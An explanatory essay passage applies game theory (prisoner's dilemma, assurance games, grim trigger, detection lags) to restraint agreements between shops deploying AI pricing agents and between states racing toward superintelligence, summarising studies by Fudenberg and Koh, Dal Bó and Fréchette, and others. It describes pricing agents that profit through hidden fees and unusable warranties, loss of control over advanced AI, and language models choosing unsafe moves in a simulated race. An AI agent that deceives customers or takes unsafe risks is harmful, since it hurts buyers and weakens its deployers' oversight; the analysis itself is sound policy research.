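So far, each owner has known its own harm at least approximately. But existing records aren't enough to establish how often agents cause accidents, so two sensible owners can reach different estimates for the same agent. Suppose the gains are again 4 and 6 and the rival's damage is 7. A skeptical owner thinks own harm is 2 for either shop, while a more worried one thinks it is 5. The skeptic sees a prisoner's dilemma and the worried owner an assurance game, so both maximize, as the two shops with unequal own harm did earlier. Both get 4 instead of 10 if the worried owner is right about the danger, and still only 7 if the skeptic is right.

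Askell and colleagues describe how disagreement about the risks can reduce trust among AI developers. If less cautious companies underestimate the risks, they see more advantage in cutting corners. Cautious companies then trust them less and expect more harm if an incautious rival gets ahead. The same reasoning applies to deployers.

A shop whose own harm really is 2 needs a penalty before it will choose restraint, but an owner who only believes the figure is 2 might change their mind after seeing evidence. Suppose both owners agree that own harm is either 1, because customers rarely notice the tricks, or 7, because they usually do. The skeptic gives the higher figure a probability of one in six and the worried owner gives it two in three, so their estimates are 2 and 5. Both then see the result of an audit, and each knows how the other will interpret it.

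| Audit result | Skeptic's estimate | Worried owner's estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 2 | 5 | Both maximize |
| Three times as likely if the danger is high | 3.3 | 6.1 | Only the skeptic maximizes |
| Ten times as likely if the danger is high | 5 | 6.7 | Both bounded |
| Four times as likely if the danger is low | 1.3 | 3 | Both maximize |

Moderately alarming evidence makes the worried owner choose restraint whatever the skeptic does, but leaves the skeptic's estimate below the lead gain of 4, so the skeptic can exploit the worried owner's restraint. Stronger evidence convinces the skeptic too, but by then the worried owner no longer needs assurance, so the two shops can restrain their agents without an agreement. Reassuring evidence leads both owners to believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

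Each owner also needs to know that the other has seen the evidence. If the skeptic privately learns of an accident and raises its estimate to 5, the worried owner, unaware of this, will still expect the skeptic to maximize. Askell and colleagues stress that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation.

### Four cases for two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause, and shows how the perceived danger interacts with one side's lead. Racing makes a state more likely to come first, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its system. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from losing control, C, falls on both states. The leader's head start, the winner's advantage over the loser, and uncertainty about the technology also matter.

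Roussel and colleagues distinguish four cases:

- In harmony, the danger is so great that both states pause.
- In preemption, both race, because they fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe. This includes the prisoner's dilemma but isn't limited to it.
- In trust, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, which is the assurance game.
- In subversion, the leader pauses out of caution while the state behind races to overtake it.

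A higher C moves evenly matched states from preemption to trust and then to harmony. Their formulas give the following thresholds:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Trust begins at C = | Harmony begins at C = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a mutual pause can last only if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds. So does greater uncertainty, because it makes the extra speed from racing less decisive. Subversion occurs only in an unequal race. With a head start of 0.2 and the other values from the first row, it occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader is then likely to win even if it pauses, while the other state has little chance unless it races. The table of audit results contains a similar case, but the owners there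 differ in their beliefs rather than their strength.

These thresholds, like those of the earlier race models, don't apply to pricing agents, because the equations assume that somebody must win and that only the winner's system can cause harm. But a deployer with a comfortable lead may well gain less from maximizing than one that is losing customers, so the weaker deployer could still cause a restraint agreement to break down.

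Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite opinion polls, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, President Biden's executive order on AI that year, and the safety institutes that several countries then founded. This evidence shows that concern spread, but not that any government's estimate of C came close to the threshold. President Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

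Their model gives both states the same C, and they leave differing beliefs to future work, but the thresholds in the first row suggest what would happen if the states disagreed. A state that estimates C at 1 races whatever its rival does. A rival that estimates C at 5 would pause if the first state did, but since the first state races, it races too. A rival that estimates C at 10 pauses alone and will probably lose the race. In either case, a mutual pause becomes possible only if the first state raises its estimate of C above 1.6.

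## Repeated play and the threat of retaliation

So far, each shop owner has chosen an agent once. In practice, an owner can rewrite the agent's instructions every month in response to what the other shop did the month before. An owner who breaks a restraint agreement gains now but may lose the rival's restraint in every later month. If that loss is large enough, both shops can do best by keeping the agreement, even when own harm is only 2 and a single choice of agent would be a prisoner's dilemma.

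### When a future loss outweighs today's gain

Suppose each owner uses a bounded agent until the other shop maximizes, then maximizes forever. Game theorists call this rule grim trigger. When own harm is 2, the payoffs are T = 12, R = 10, P = 7 and S = 3. An owner who keeps the agreement gets 10 every period, while one who breaks it gets 12 once and 7 every period after that.

To compare the two, we need the discount factor, δ, a number from 0 to 1 that gives today's value of one unit of payoff next period. Impatience lowers it, and so does the chance that there will be no next period. An owner who would value next year's money at 90% of this year's, but who sees a 30% chance that one of the shops will have closed by then, has a discount factor of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

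Keeping the agreement is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator is what the offender gains from the breach, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls once retaliation begins. For the shops, the condition is δ ≥ 2/5. If a period is a month, almost any solvent business meets it.

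Using the four quantities from earlier, the threshold is (a − h)/(a + x − c), where a is the lead gain, h is own harm, x is the rival's damage and c is the catch-up gain. Own harm makes restraint easier to sustain even when it is too small to end the dilemma. With no own harm, δ would have to be at least 0.8, and each million of own harm lowers that minimum by 0.2.

The damage a rival does also matters in repeated play, because an owner who breaks an agreement suffers it later. In a single choice, it gave neither owner a reason to keep the agreement. If x rises from 7 to 20, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.11. Warnings about destructive competition between agents may therefore do some good, provided that the shops expect to keep competing and can see what the other is doing.

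The threat of retaliation is weakest when maximizing agents mainly take customers from each other. The lead gain, the catch-up gain and the rival's damage are then about equal, and the threshold for δ becomes 1 − h/a. If taking the lead is worth 1 million and own harm is 100,000, δ must be at least 0.9. The threshold is this high because each shop is only 100,000 worse off when both maximize than under joint restraint.

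### Breaches that take time to notice

Anyone who goes through the checkout can find a hidden fee. A warranty on which nobody can successfully claim may go unnoticed until the bicycles start to break. If the rival notices a breach only after L periods, the offender collects T for all of them, and the condition becomes

δ^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

If it takes four periods to notice, δ must be about 0.80 instead of 0.4.

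Whether an owner keeps the agreement depends on how much calendar time passes before a breach is found, regardless of the length of a period. An owner with a discount factor of 0.9 a year would keep it even if a breach stayed hidden for up to 8.7 years. At 0.63 a year, the limit is about two years. These limits suggest that an annual inspection of logs could be enough to deter a breach between two stable businesses. But they assume that the gains stay the same throughout and that the injured shop is still there to retaliate. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which the next section covers, deals with lags between rivals who share the risk of a disaster.

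### A repeated dilemma is an assurance game

Grim trigger pays only if the other owner follows something like it. Suppose each owner can choose between restraining the agent until betrayed and always maximizing. With δ = 0.6, the totals over all periods are:

| | Rival restrains until betrayed | Rival always maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain until betrayed** | 25 | 13.5 |
| **Always maximize** | 22.5 | 17.5 |

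Two restrained shops each get 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25. A restrained shop that meets a maximizer gets 3 in the first period and 7 in every later one, for a total of 13.5. Each owner does best by matching the other, so the choice between whole plans is an assurance game, even though each single period is a prisoner's dilemma. The critical confidence is 4/(2.5 + 4), or about 62%, so restraint is an owner's best choice only if the rival is at least that likely to be restrained.

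Retaliation therefore makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it, and all the doubts of the previous section return. The payoff S, which doesn't appear in the grim-trigger condition, affects the critical confidence, because an owner who tries restraint first may lose the first round. Slow detection prolongs that loss as well as the offender's gain:

| Discount factor | Confidence needed if owners notice a breach after 1 period | After 2 periods | After 4 periods |
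|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | Restraint fails | Restraint fails |
| 0.6 | 62% | Restraint fails | Restraint fails |
| 0.8 | 29% | 55% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 27% | 52% |

At δ = 0.8 and a lag of four periods, joint restraint is still an equilibrium, but an owner would try it only if almost certain that the rival would too. An auditor who shortened the lag to one period would reduce the required confidence to 29%, even without imposing penalties.

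Many plans besides the two in the table are possible. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. Each shop can guarantee itself 7 by maximizing. In one equilibrium, the first shop maximizes every third period while the second always stays restrained, so the first averages 10.7 and the second 7.7. The second accepts this because it would get only 7 if the arrangement broke down. Permanent maximizing by both shops is also an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium will occur, so a written agreement may be useful even if no court enforces it, because it specifies which pattern both owners are supposed to follow.

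### What people do when the dilemma repeats

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested the same comparison with 266 students at New York University. A computer decided at random after each round whether a pair would play again, so the probability of another round served as the discount factor. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, and R was 32, 40 or 48. Each student played between 23 and 77 of these repeated games, with partners drawn at random. The critical confidence here compares grim trigger with always defecting:

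| Chance of another round | R | Critical confidence | Cooperation in first rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | No confidence is enough | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 85% |

In five of the six versions, cooperation could be an equilibrium, but most students cooperated in only two of them. The bicycle shops' critical confidence of 62% falls between those of two versions in which 19% and 39% of first moves were cooperative. If the owners behaved like these students, most would start by maximizing.

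Students were also more likely to cooperate in the first round with a new partner if their last partner had done so. When cooperation was risk-dominant (a critical confidence below 50%), first-round cooperation rose from 47% early in the session to 71% much later. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, the rate fell from 31% to 22%.

The same two economists, Dal Bó and Fréchette, later pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices, in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016). By the seventh repeated game, 56% of participants cooperated in the first round where cooperation was risk-dominant, and 16% did where it was not. Where cooperation was possible in equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as often as in a dilemma played once. For the shops, restraint becomes possible in equilibrium at a discount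 factor of 0.4 but risk-dominant only above two thirds. Even where cooperation was risk-dominant, its rate varied widely, and it became common only where the conditions strongly favored it.

In these results, the chance of another round affects experienced players much more than beginners. With one set of payoffs, the survey estimates that raising that chance from about 10% to 90% increases initial cooperation by 13 percentage points among beginners and by 61 points among people playing their fifteenth repeated game. Deployers choosing agents have no such series of earlier games to learn from, but their lawyers and managers have experience of other long business relationships and may handle a restraint agreement better than students handle their first game.

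The survey also found that always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat account for the majority of what participants did in most versions of the game. Tit-for-tat starts with cooperation and then copies the other player's previous move. So people retaliate roughly as the theory requires, and most of those who cooperate appear to do it for the sake of later rounds. The survey found no reliable link between altruism and cooperation in games where cooperation could be an equilibrium.

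### When retaliation hurts the retaliator

A threat deters only if the other side believes that the injured party will carry it out. When own harm is 2, retaliation is easy to believe, because an owner whose rival maximizes gets 7 by maximizing too and only 3 by holding back. Permanent retaliation is harder to believe, because after a few months of retaliation both owners would rather return to 10 each.

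If own harm exceeds the catch-up gain of 6, an owner who retaliates by maximizing loses more than it regains. This doesn't matter when both shops are in that position, since neither wants to maximize in the first place, but it matters a great deal when the shops differ. In the earlier pair, the shop with a disposable name has own harm of 2 and the family business has own harm of 7. The shop with the disposable name gains 2 by breaking the agreement. The family business can respond with a maximizing agent, which cuts the offender's payoff from 12 to 7 but also lowers its own from 3 to 2. It would never do this forever, and the other shop knows it, so the deployer with the most to fear from its own agent makes the least convincing threat.

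A short punishment can fix this. Suppose both shops maximize for one period after a breach and then return to restraint. If the family business doesn't retaliate, the offender keeps maximizing until it does. Retaliating now costs the family business 1 million but returns it to 10 million one period sooner, which is worthwhile if its discount factor is at least 1/8. The other shop loses 3 million for only one period, so the punishment deters it only if its discount factor is at least 2/3, rather than 0.4. Milder retaliation is therefore more credible but works only against a more patient opponent.

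This repair has limits. If a maximizing agent threatened the family business with an expected loss of 100, the business would need a discount factor of about 0.93 to carry out even one period of retaliation. If the agent could destroy the business, there might be no later restraint to benefit from. The same problem can affect a state that threatens to answer a race to superintelligence by racing too. In the earlier two-state model with a 20% risk of catastrophe, that threat is credible because racing second gives −18 and staying out gives −26, but this depends on the model's assumption that the second racer adds no danger. If a second project added enough danger, the state would rather stay out, and its threat would not be credible.

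Retaliation by maximizing also harms shops that kept the agreement. If one of a city's ten shops breaks the agreement and the other nine retaliate, they take customers from one another as well as from the offender. Customers and insurers can punish the offender alone, as a later section explains.

### False alarms and forgiveness

So far, the owners have always found out who broke the agreement, even if late. Usually an owner sees only falling sales, which a maximizing rival or a rainy spring might have caused. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem for cartels that have to police themselves while demand fluctuates. In their model, companies see the market price but not each other's output. They hold back production while the price stays high and compete hard for a fixed time after it drops. Price wars therefore break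 out even when nobody has cheated. Every company may know that the others kept to the agreement, but it still has to join the price war, because cheating would be profitable if a low price had no consequences.

The same reasoning works for restraint agreements, including lawful ones. Suppose the city's consumer authority publishes the number of complaints about online bicycle sales each month. The number is high in 10% of months when both agents are bounded and in 80% of months when one maximizes. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9 and own harm of 2, permanent retaliation after one bad month would deter breaches. But false alarms would soon end the agreement, so its value to each shop would only equal that of a steady monthly payoff of 8.6. Two months of retaliation would also deter breaches and would raise that value to 9.6, while one month would be too short to deter them. The best punishment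 is the shortest one that deters breaches, and better information would permit a shorter one.

With a public number, both owners know when retaliation starts and ends. If each relies on their own sales figures, one may retaliate against a breach that never happened, which the other sees as an unprovoked attack. If both play tit-for-tat, a single misreading sets off alternating retaliation. Each shop's payoff then switches between 12 and 3 until another mistake breaks the pattern, averaging about 7.5 instead of 10. An injured owner who recognized the mistake would do better to let it pass. At δ = 0.6, starting the cycle is worth 21.6 and forgiving is worth 25, so tit-for-tat isn't fully credible either.

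People seem to manage noise better than these examples suggest. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey describes an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber in which, in most versions, the computer reversed each choice with a probability of one in eight. Participants could see the altered choice but not the intended one. They cooperated about as much as the survey would predict without noise, or more. In an experiment by Embrey and colleagues, partners on a joint project saw only whether it had succeeded. Many started out cooperating, but far fewer pairs were still cooperating at the end, as one would expect if failures led to retaliation. Forgiving plans were more common where the theory favored short punishments.

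Deployers also have information that the companies in Green and Porter's model lacked. An agent's instructions and logs record what its owner told it to do, so an inspector can tell whether a bad result came from a breach or from something else, such as a wet spring. This works only if the logs are complete, and even then they wouldn't show whether a set of bounded agents was serving a maximizing planner that the owner hadn't disclosed.

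### Better agents and the last round

The threat of retaliation restrains owners only if they expect to play again. If both owners know that the city will close the market after the tenth period, neither can be punished for maximizing in that period, so both maximize. Since both will maximize in the tenth period whatever happens in the ninth, neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth either, and so on back to the first. Real people don't follow this reasoning all the way. Pedro Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) compared dilemmas that ended at random with dilemmas of the same expected length that had a known last round, and found more cooperation when the ending was random. In other experiments with a known last round, cooperation typically holds up for a while and then collapses.

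Few deployers have a closing date, but a new generation of agents can have a similar effect. If a new model raised the lead gain from 4 to 8 and changed nothing else, the grim-trigger threshold would rise from 0.4 to 0.67. Two owners with a discount factor of 0.6 could sustain restraint with today's agents but not with the new ones. If both know that the new model arrives next month, the agreement fails now, because neither has any future restraint by the other to lose. If they don't know when it will arrive, they can sustain restraint until it does, as long as the chance of its arriving in any given period is below one in three.

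Progress can support restraint. If all the gains and losses grow in the same proportion, a breach today puts larger future payoffs at risk, which has the same effect as greater patience. Restraint becomes harder to sustain when the gain from taking the lead grows faster than the harm retaliation can do. Slow detection also does more damage when agents improve rapidly. A shop that takes six months to notice a breach may have to retaliate against a rival whose agent has spent those months gathering customers and data.

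In the extreme case, a breach ends the game in the offender's favor. A shop might bankrupt its rival before the rival reacts, or a state might use a superintelligence to make itself permanently dominant. Suppose a breach at own harm of 2 gives the offender a 10% chance of lasting dominance, worth 50 a period, and otherwise leads to permanent retaliation, worth 7 a period. After the first period, the offender can expect 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 7 = 11.3 a period, compared with 10 for keeping the agreement. Whenever the chance of dominance is above about 7%, even an infinitely patient owner does better by breaking the agreement.

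This makes the size of the winner's advantage matter more than in an ordinary dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to build advanced AI would dominate the rest. If they are right, the losers could still retaliate, and the threat would keep much of its deterrent effect. Bicycle shops rarely gain permanent dominance, although a small shop with little money in reserve may be right to worry that it won't survive long enough to retaliate.

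### Retaliation in a simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the source of the earlier example of slowly accumulating harm, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave when an opponent can respond. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, who played online in pairs as rival companies developing a technology. A safe move advanced a company one step, and an unsafe move advanced it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front won 100 points, but a winner could lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the winner's share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

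The payoffs within each round form a deadlock, but if each player had to commit to always safe or always unsafe, the expected totals for the whole race would make it an assurance game at both 60% and 90% risk. From the payoffs that Fernández Domingos and Han give, the critical confidence would be about 68% at 60% risk and only 3% at 90%. The prediction is similar when players can react to each other. In a version with four simple plans, the equilibrium at 60% risk is to play unsafe throughout or to open with an unsafe move and then copy the opponent. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to open safely and then copy.

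The participants didn't behave that way. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that people would choose more safely at 90% than at 60%, but after the first round, unsafe moves made up about 56% of choices at both levels. Their other preregistered prediction, that people's general attitude to risk would explain their choices, also failed. Unsafe play was higher, at 64%, in a 10% version that the researchers added after seeing the first results, so people did respond to the risk, but not to the difference between 60% and 90%.

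This result counts against the argument that actors will show restraint if the harm to themselves is large enough. As in that argument, the risk fell only on the player who took it, and raising it by half had no measurable effect. However, the stakes were small, with bonuses of at most £5, and a player who finished behind escaped the risk altogether. A company facing bankruptcy might weigh the risk more carefully.

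The opponent's behavior was a better predictor. When the opponent had just played unsafe, the odds of an unsafe reply were roughly twice as high. People who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing that their registered predictions had failed. In the regression they registered, the link to the opponent's last move was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. They also warn that the link may not be causal, because each move depends on everything both players have done before.

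If the link is real, it shows that people carry out the retaliation that grim trigger and tit-for-tat depend on. It doesn't show that the prospect of retaliation deterred anyone, and that prospect can't have deterred many, since more than half of all moves were unsafe. The copying of unsafe moves probably carries over from development races to the choice of agent, because it requires only two rivals who watch each other. The pressure on those who fall behind may not carry over, because it depends on a large prize for finishing first.

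Deployers may also leave some of the retaliation to their agents. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The share was 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for its Claude Opus 5.

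The models also differed in how well their opponent's last move predicted their next one. It was the best predictor for Claude Sonnet 5, as it was for people, but almost useless for GPT-5-nano. Claude Opus 5 appeared to imitate its opponent, another copy of itself, only because both responded to the risk in the same way, nearly always playing unsafe when it was low and safe when it was high. That is closer to a deployer weighing its own harm than to retaliation.

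Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested. They also checked whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the race. It recalled 97% of the rules but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time, so a model's moves may look strategic even when it has the state of the race wrong. They didn't run this check on the seven models.

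The models' behavior also depended on their instructions. Describing the company's executive as highly willing to take risks, rather than highly cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in every model tested this way. Because the size of the effect varied by model, a shop owner who wants to know whether a rival's agent will show restraint or retaliate needs to know both the model and its instructions.

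## A dynamic model in which rivals share the risk of disaster

In that simulated race, a company's unsafe moves put only its own winnings at risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that would both lose their profits in a disaster. They examine when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. The model concerns the speed of AI development, so only some of its results apply to the choice of agent.

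### Two firms and a moving safety level

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so a firm that pauses keeps what it has. Safety improves at a fixed speed g, which is below 1 and which neither firm controls. Safety could stand for alignment research or for how well institutions have prepared.

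A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen only when the leader is above the safety level. The danger stays the same or grows as the leader moves further above that level. Only the leader's position matters, so a rival just behind it adds no danger. If the leader pauses above the safety level, the danger remains until safety catches up.

A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. In the paper's example, where α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that raises its capability by 0.1 earns about 22% more, or about 11% more if its rival advances by the same amount. Because α is always larger than β, firms that advance together both earn more.

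If both race, they move further and further above safety, and disaster is inevitable. If they start level with safety and both advance at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, they never face danger, but their profits grow more slowly.

### Effective hazard and its two cutoffs

A hazard is the rate at which disasters tend to happen. At a constant hazard of 0.9, the chance of a disaster within one unit of time is about 59%. In a race, the hazard usually rises as the leader gets further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this changing hazard with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give a race starting level with safety the same value to the firms as the changing one does. Later danger counts for less because firms discount later profits and may not survive long enough to face it.

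When both firms pace instead of racing, each gives up (1 − g)α of growth from its own progress but avoids (1 − g)β of damage because its rival also slows down. Both therefore prefer joint pacing when the effective hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β). A leader that slows down alone gives up the same (1 − g)α but avoids none of that damage, so it slows down only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α.

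| Effective hazard | In the example, with g = 1/2 | Do both race in equilibrium? | Do both pace in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | No | Yes |

The middle range is (1 − g)β wide, which equals the damage a firm avoids when its rival also slows down. If rivals did not hurt each other, β would be 0 and the range would disappear.

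An equilibrium in this table is a pair of plans that depend only on the firms' current positions, where each plan is the best reply to the other from every position, including those in which one firm is ahead. Below the lower cutoff, permanent pacing isn't an equilibrium even if firms can make threats based on past behavior. A firm that races can secure at least the value of a joint race whatever its rival does, and in this range that is worth more than pacing.

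### Which games these are

The three ranges only loosely resemble a prisoner's dilemma, an assurance game and harmony. To check the resemblance, suppose each firm had to choose once between racing forever and pacing forever, starting level with safety. The payoffs below use the example's values, including a discount rate of 3, with a hazard that is the same at any distance above safety. Each payoff is the total value of a firm's future profits when its initial profit is 1 per unit of time.

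| Hazard | T | R | P | S | Game if speeds are fixed | Equilibrium if firms can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Deadlock | Both race |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both race, or both pace |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 | Assurance game | Both pace |

The lowest range is a deadlock because both firms earn more by racing than by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about society's losses.

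In the middle range, the firms' ability to respond to each other turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, as it did for the two bicycle shops. A firm that starts racing no longer gets the 0.42 it would get if its rival stayed slow, because the rival starts racing too.

The highest range comes close to harmony, but only for a firm that is ahead. Such a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will. A firm that is level with a rival committed to racing would lose profit by slowing down and be no safer, because the rival would then become the leader and set the hazard for both.

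### What it costs to slow down first

In Fudenberg and Koh's worked example, the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above safety, and the effective hazard is 0.9. One firm is level with safety and 0.1 ahead of the other. The leader can slow to the speed of safety while its rival races for 0.2 units of time to catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the former leader starts racing again, without its lead.

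Against a rival that always races, the leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing from the start, so slowing down first lowers its payoff by about 1.5%. If the rival also slows down after catching up, the paper's formulas give the leader about 0.370, which is 7% more than racing. The leader should therefore try slowing down if it sees at least a 17% chance that its rival will follow. This threshold is low because the leader soon sees what its rival does and can reverse its decision. With fixed speeds and a constant hazard of 0.9, slowing down would not be worthwhile however confident the leader was that its rival would follow.

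A follower can race to catch up without breaking the agreement. It adds no danger while it is behind, and if it moved more slowly, the leader would have to wait longer and might give up. A restraint agreement that held every rival at its current position could therefore work less well than one that let followers catch up.

Pacing also has to start early enough. If the firms are already far ahead of safety, they race on, because waiting for it to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and remaining in danger throughout the wait. At a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 0.12 units of time. In that time, a racing firm's own progress would raise its profit by 28%. So firms that could have kept an agreement made at the start may be unable to keep one made later.

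### Threats and taking turns

The pacing described so far involves no punishment for past behavior. Fudenberg and Koh also examine grim trigger, with a permanent race as the retaliation. They prove a result for a wider class of profits, as long as three conditions hold:

- A firm's own progress always raises its profit at a rate of at least α.
- A rival's progress never raises it.
- The hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, however far the leader is from safety.

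Permanent pacing is then an equilibrium if and only if each firm prefers it to a joint race at every level of capability they will reach. When this condition holds, a grim trigger strategy can sustain pacing.

The threat to retaliate is believable because the hazard is limited. Retaliating exposes a firm to more danger, but below the limit the profit from racing always outweighs the added danger. With a higher hazard, the firm might prefer to ignore the breach, like the family business that had most to fear from its own agent. The grim-trigger result doesn't cover the worked example, where the hazard keeps growing with distance and so has no such limit. Pacing is still an equilibrium there because the leader is willing to wait.

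The same threat can support a more dangerous bargain. If the hazard is constant and in the middle range, and the discount rate and the hazard sum to less than α, both firms can earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. The firms in the example are too impatient for this, but more patient ones might agree to it. An agreement that benefits its members can therefore leave everyone else exposed to a disaster.

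### Progress that a rival cannot see

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. In the last part of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a new model starts to earn profits, create danger and become visible to the rival only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly speeds up therefore races for a full lag before its rival notices, and keeps the resulting lead even if the rival races from then on.

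Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag. When the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. In the middle range, if the hazard's ceiling stays below (1 − g)α, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. With the example's other values and a constant hazard, the paper's formula gives these limits:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
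| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 |

At a hazard of 0.9, a firm that raced in secret for 0.61 units of time would gain a lead of 0.3. In the open race that followed, it would earn about 36% more than if the two firms were level, just enough to offset the danger and the loss of the agreement. The less dangerous the technology, the sooner firms need to see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each firm could shorten the lag.

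But faster detection doesn't always help. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), each firm either advances at full speed or stops for good. Danger comes only from developing the technology, so it ends once both have stopped. When one firm stops, the other finds out after a random delay. Each firm also suspects that the other may be a type that never stops.

In one example, a firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. Even this can be enough for cooperation, because disaster is so likely that a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race. If the average delay in noticing that a rival has stopped is about 3 units of time, two willing firms may both stop at once or may both race forever. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3, they always race forever, because each would rather keep going until it has seen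 the other stop. With shorter delays, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a willing rival will soon notice and follow.

Moderately good inspections could therefore do harm by encouraging everyone to wait for someone else to go first. This problem should be milder for deployers, because an owner who switches to a bounded agent can switch back. Deployers could also avoid it by agreeing to switch on the same date and having inspectors report quickly afterwards.

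### Faster safety and greater patience

Faster safety progress favors pacing, because firms that keep to the safety level then give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. A constant hazard of 0.9 would then be well above both cutoffs. When the hazard grows with a firm's distance above the safety level, the effective hazard falls too, because a racing firm pulls away from safety more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this drop in hazard never outweighs the fall in the cutoffs, as long as each further step above safety adds no more hazard than the one before.

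Safety research alone may not end the race. With α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that grows in proportion to distance, racing remains an equilibrium however close g gets to 1, unless each unit of distance adds more than about 4 to the hazard.

More patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in a race. In the worked example, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.12, which is enough to rule out universal racing. If the hazard is constant above safety, patience doesn't change the cutoffs or the effective hazard.

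### From the speed of development to the ambition of agents

We can apply the model to deployers by treating capability as the ambition and freedom an owner gives an agent, and safety as the owner's ability to supervise it. Pacing then means raising an agent's spending limit or permissions only as fast as audits and monitoring improve. A restraint agreement of this kind would set a schedule of rising limits, which may be easier to accept than a permanent cap. But both firms in the model know the safety level exactly, whereas no retailer knows how much freedom is safe to give a pricing agent.

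The model fits best if a city has two large bicycle shops that can see what each other's agents are doing, and serious misbehavior by either agent would lead the city to ban automated pricing. The ban would hurt both shops, and whether it came would probably depend on the more aggressive agent. If the shops can inspect each other's logs, one shop could tighten its agent's limits first, watch the other for a month, and lose little if the other didn't follow.

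Even in this case, a lead gained in secret may not last. A firm in the model can't catch up with a rival already racing at full speed, but a shop owner can rewrite an agent's instructions in an afternoon. If a rival could catch up as soon as it discovered a breach, the longest tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.9 would rise from 0.61 to about 1.06. Customers and data gained in the meantime by the shop that broke the agreement would lower that limit.

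**When the harm stays with one deployer.** Refunds, lawsuits and deleted databases mostly hurt the firm whose agent caused them. Harm also stays with the firm that caused it in the AI race that Pham and colleagues gave to language models, even in their version for more than two companies. If we change Fudenberg and Koh's model to work this way, assume a constant hazard, and ignore what a survivor gains from its rival's ruin, each firm fully controls its own danger. The highest range then becomes true harmony, since a firm can protect itself whatever its rival does.

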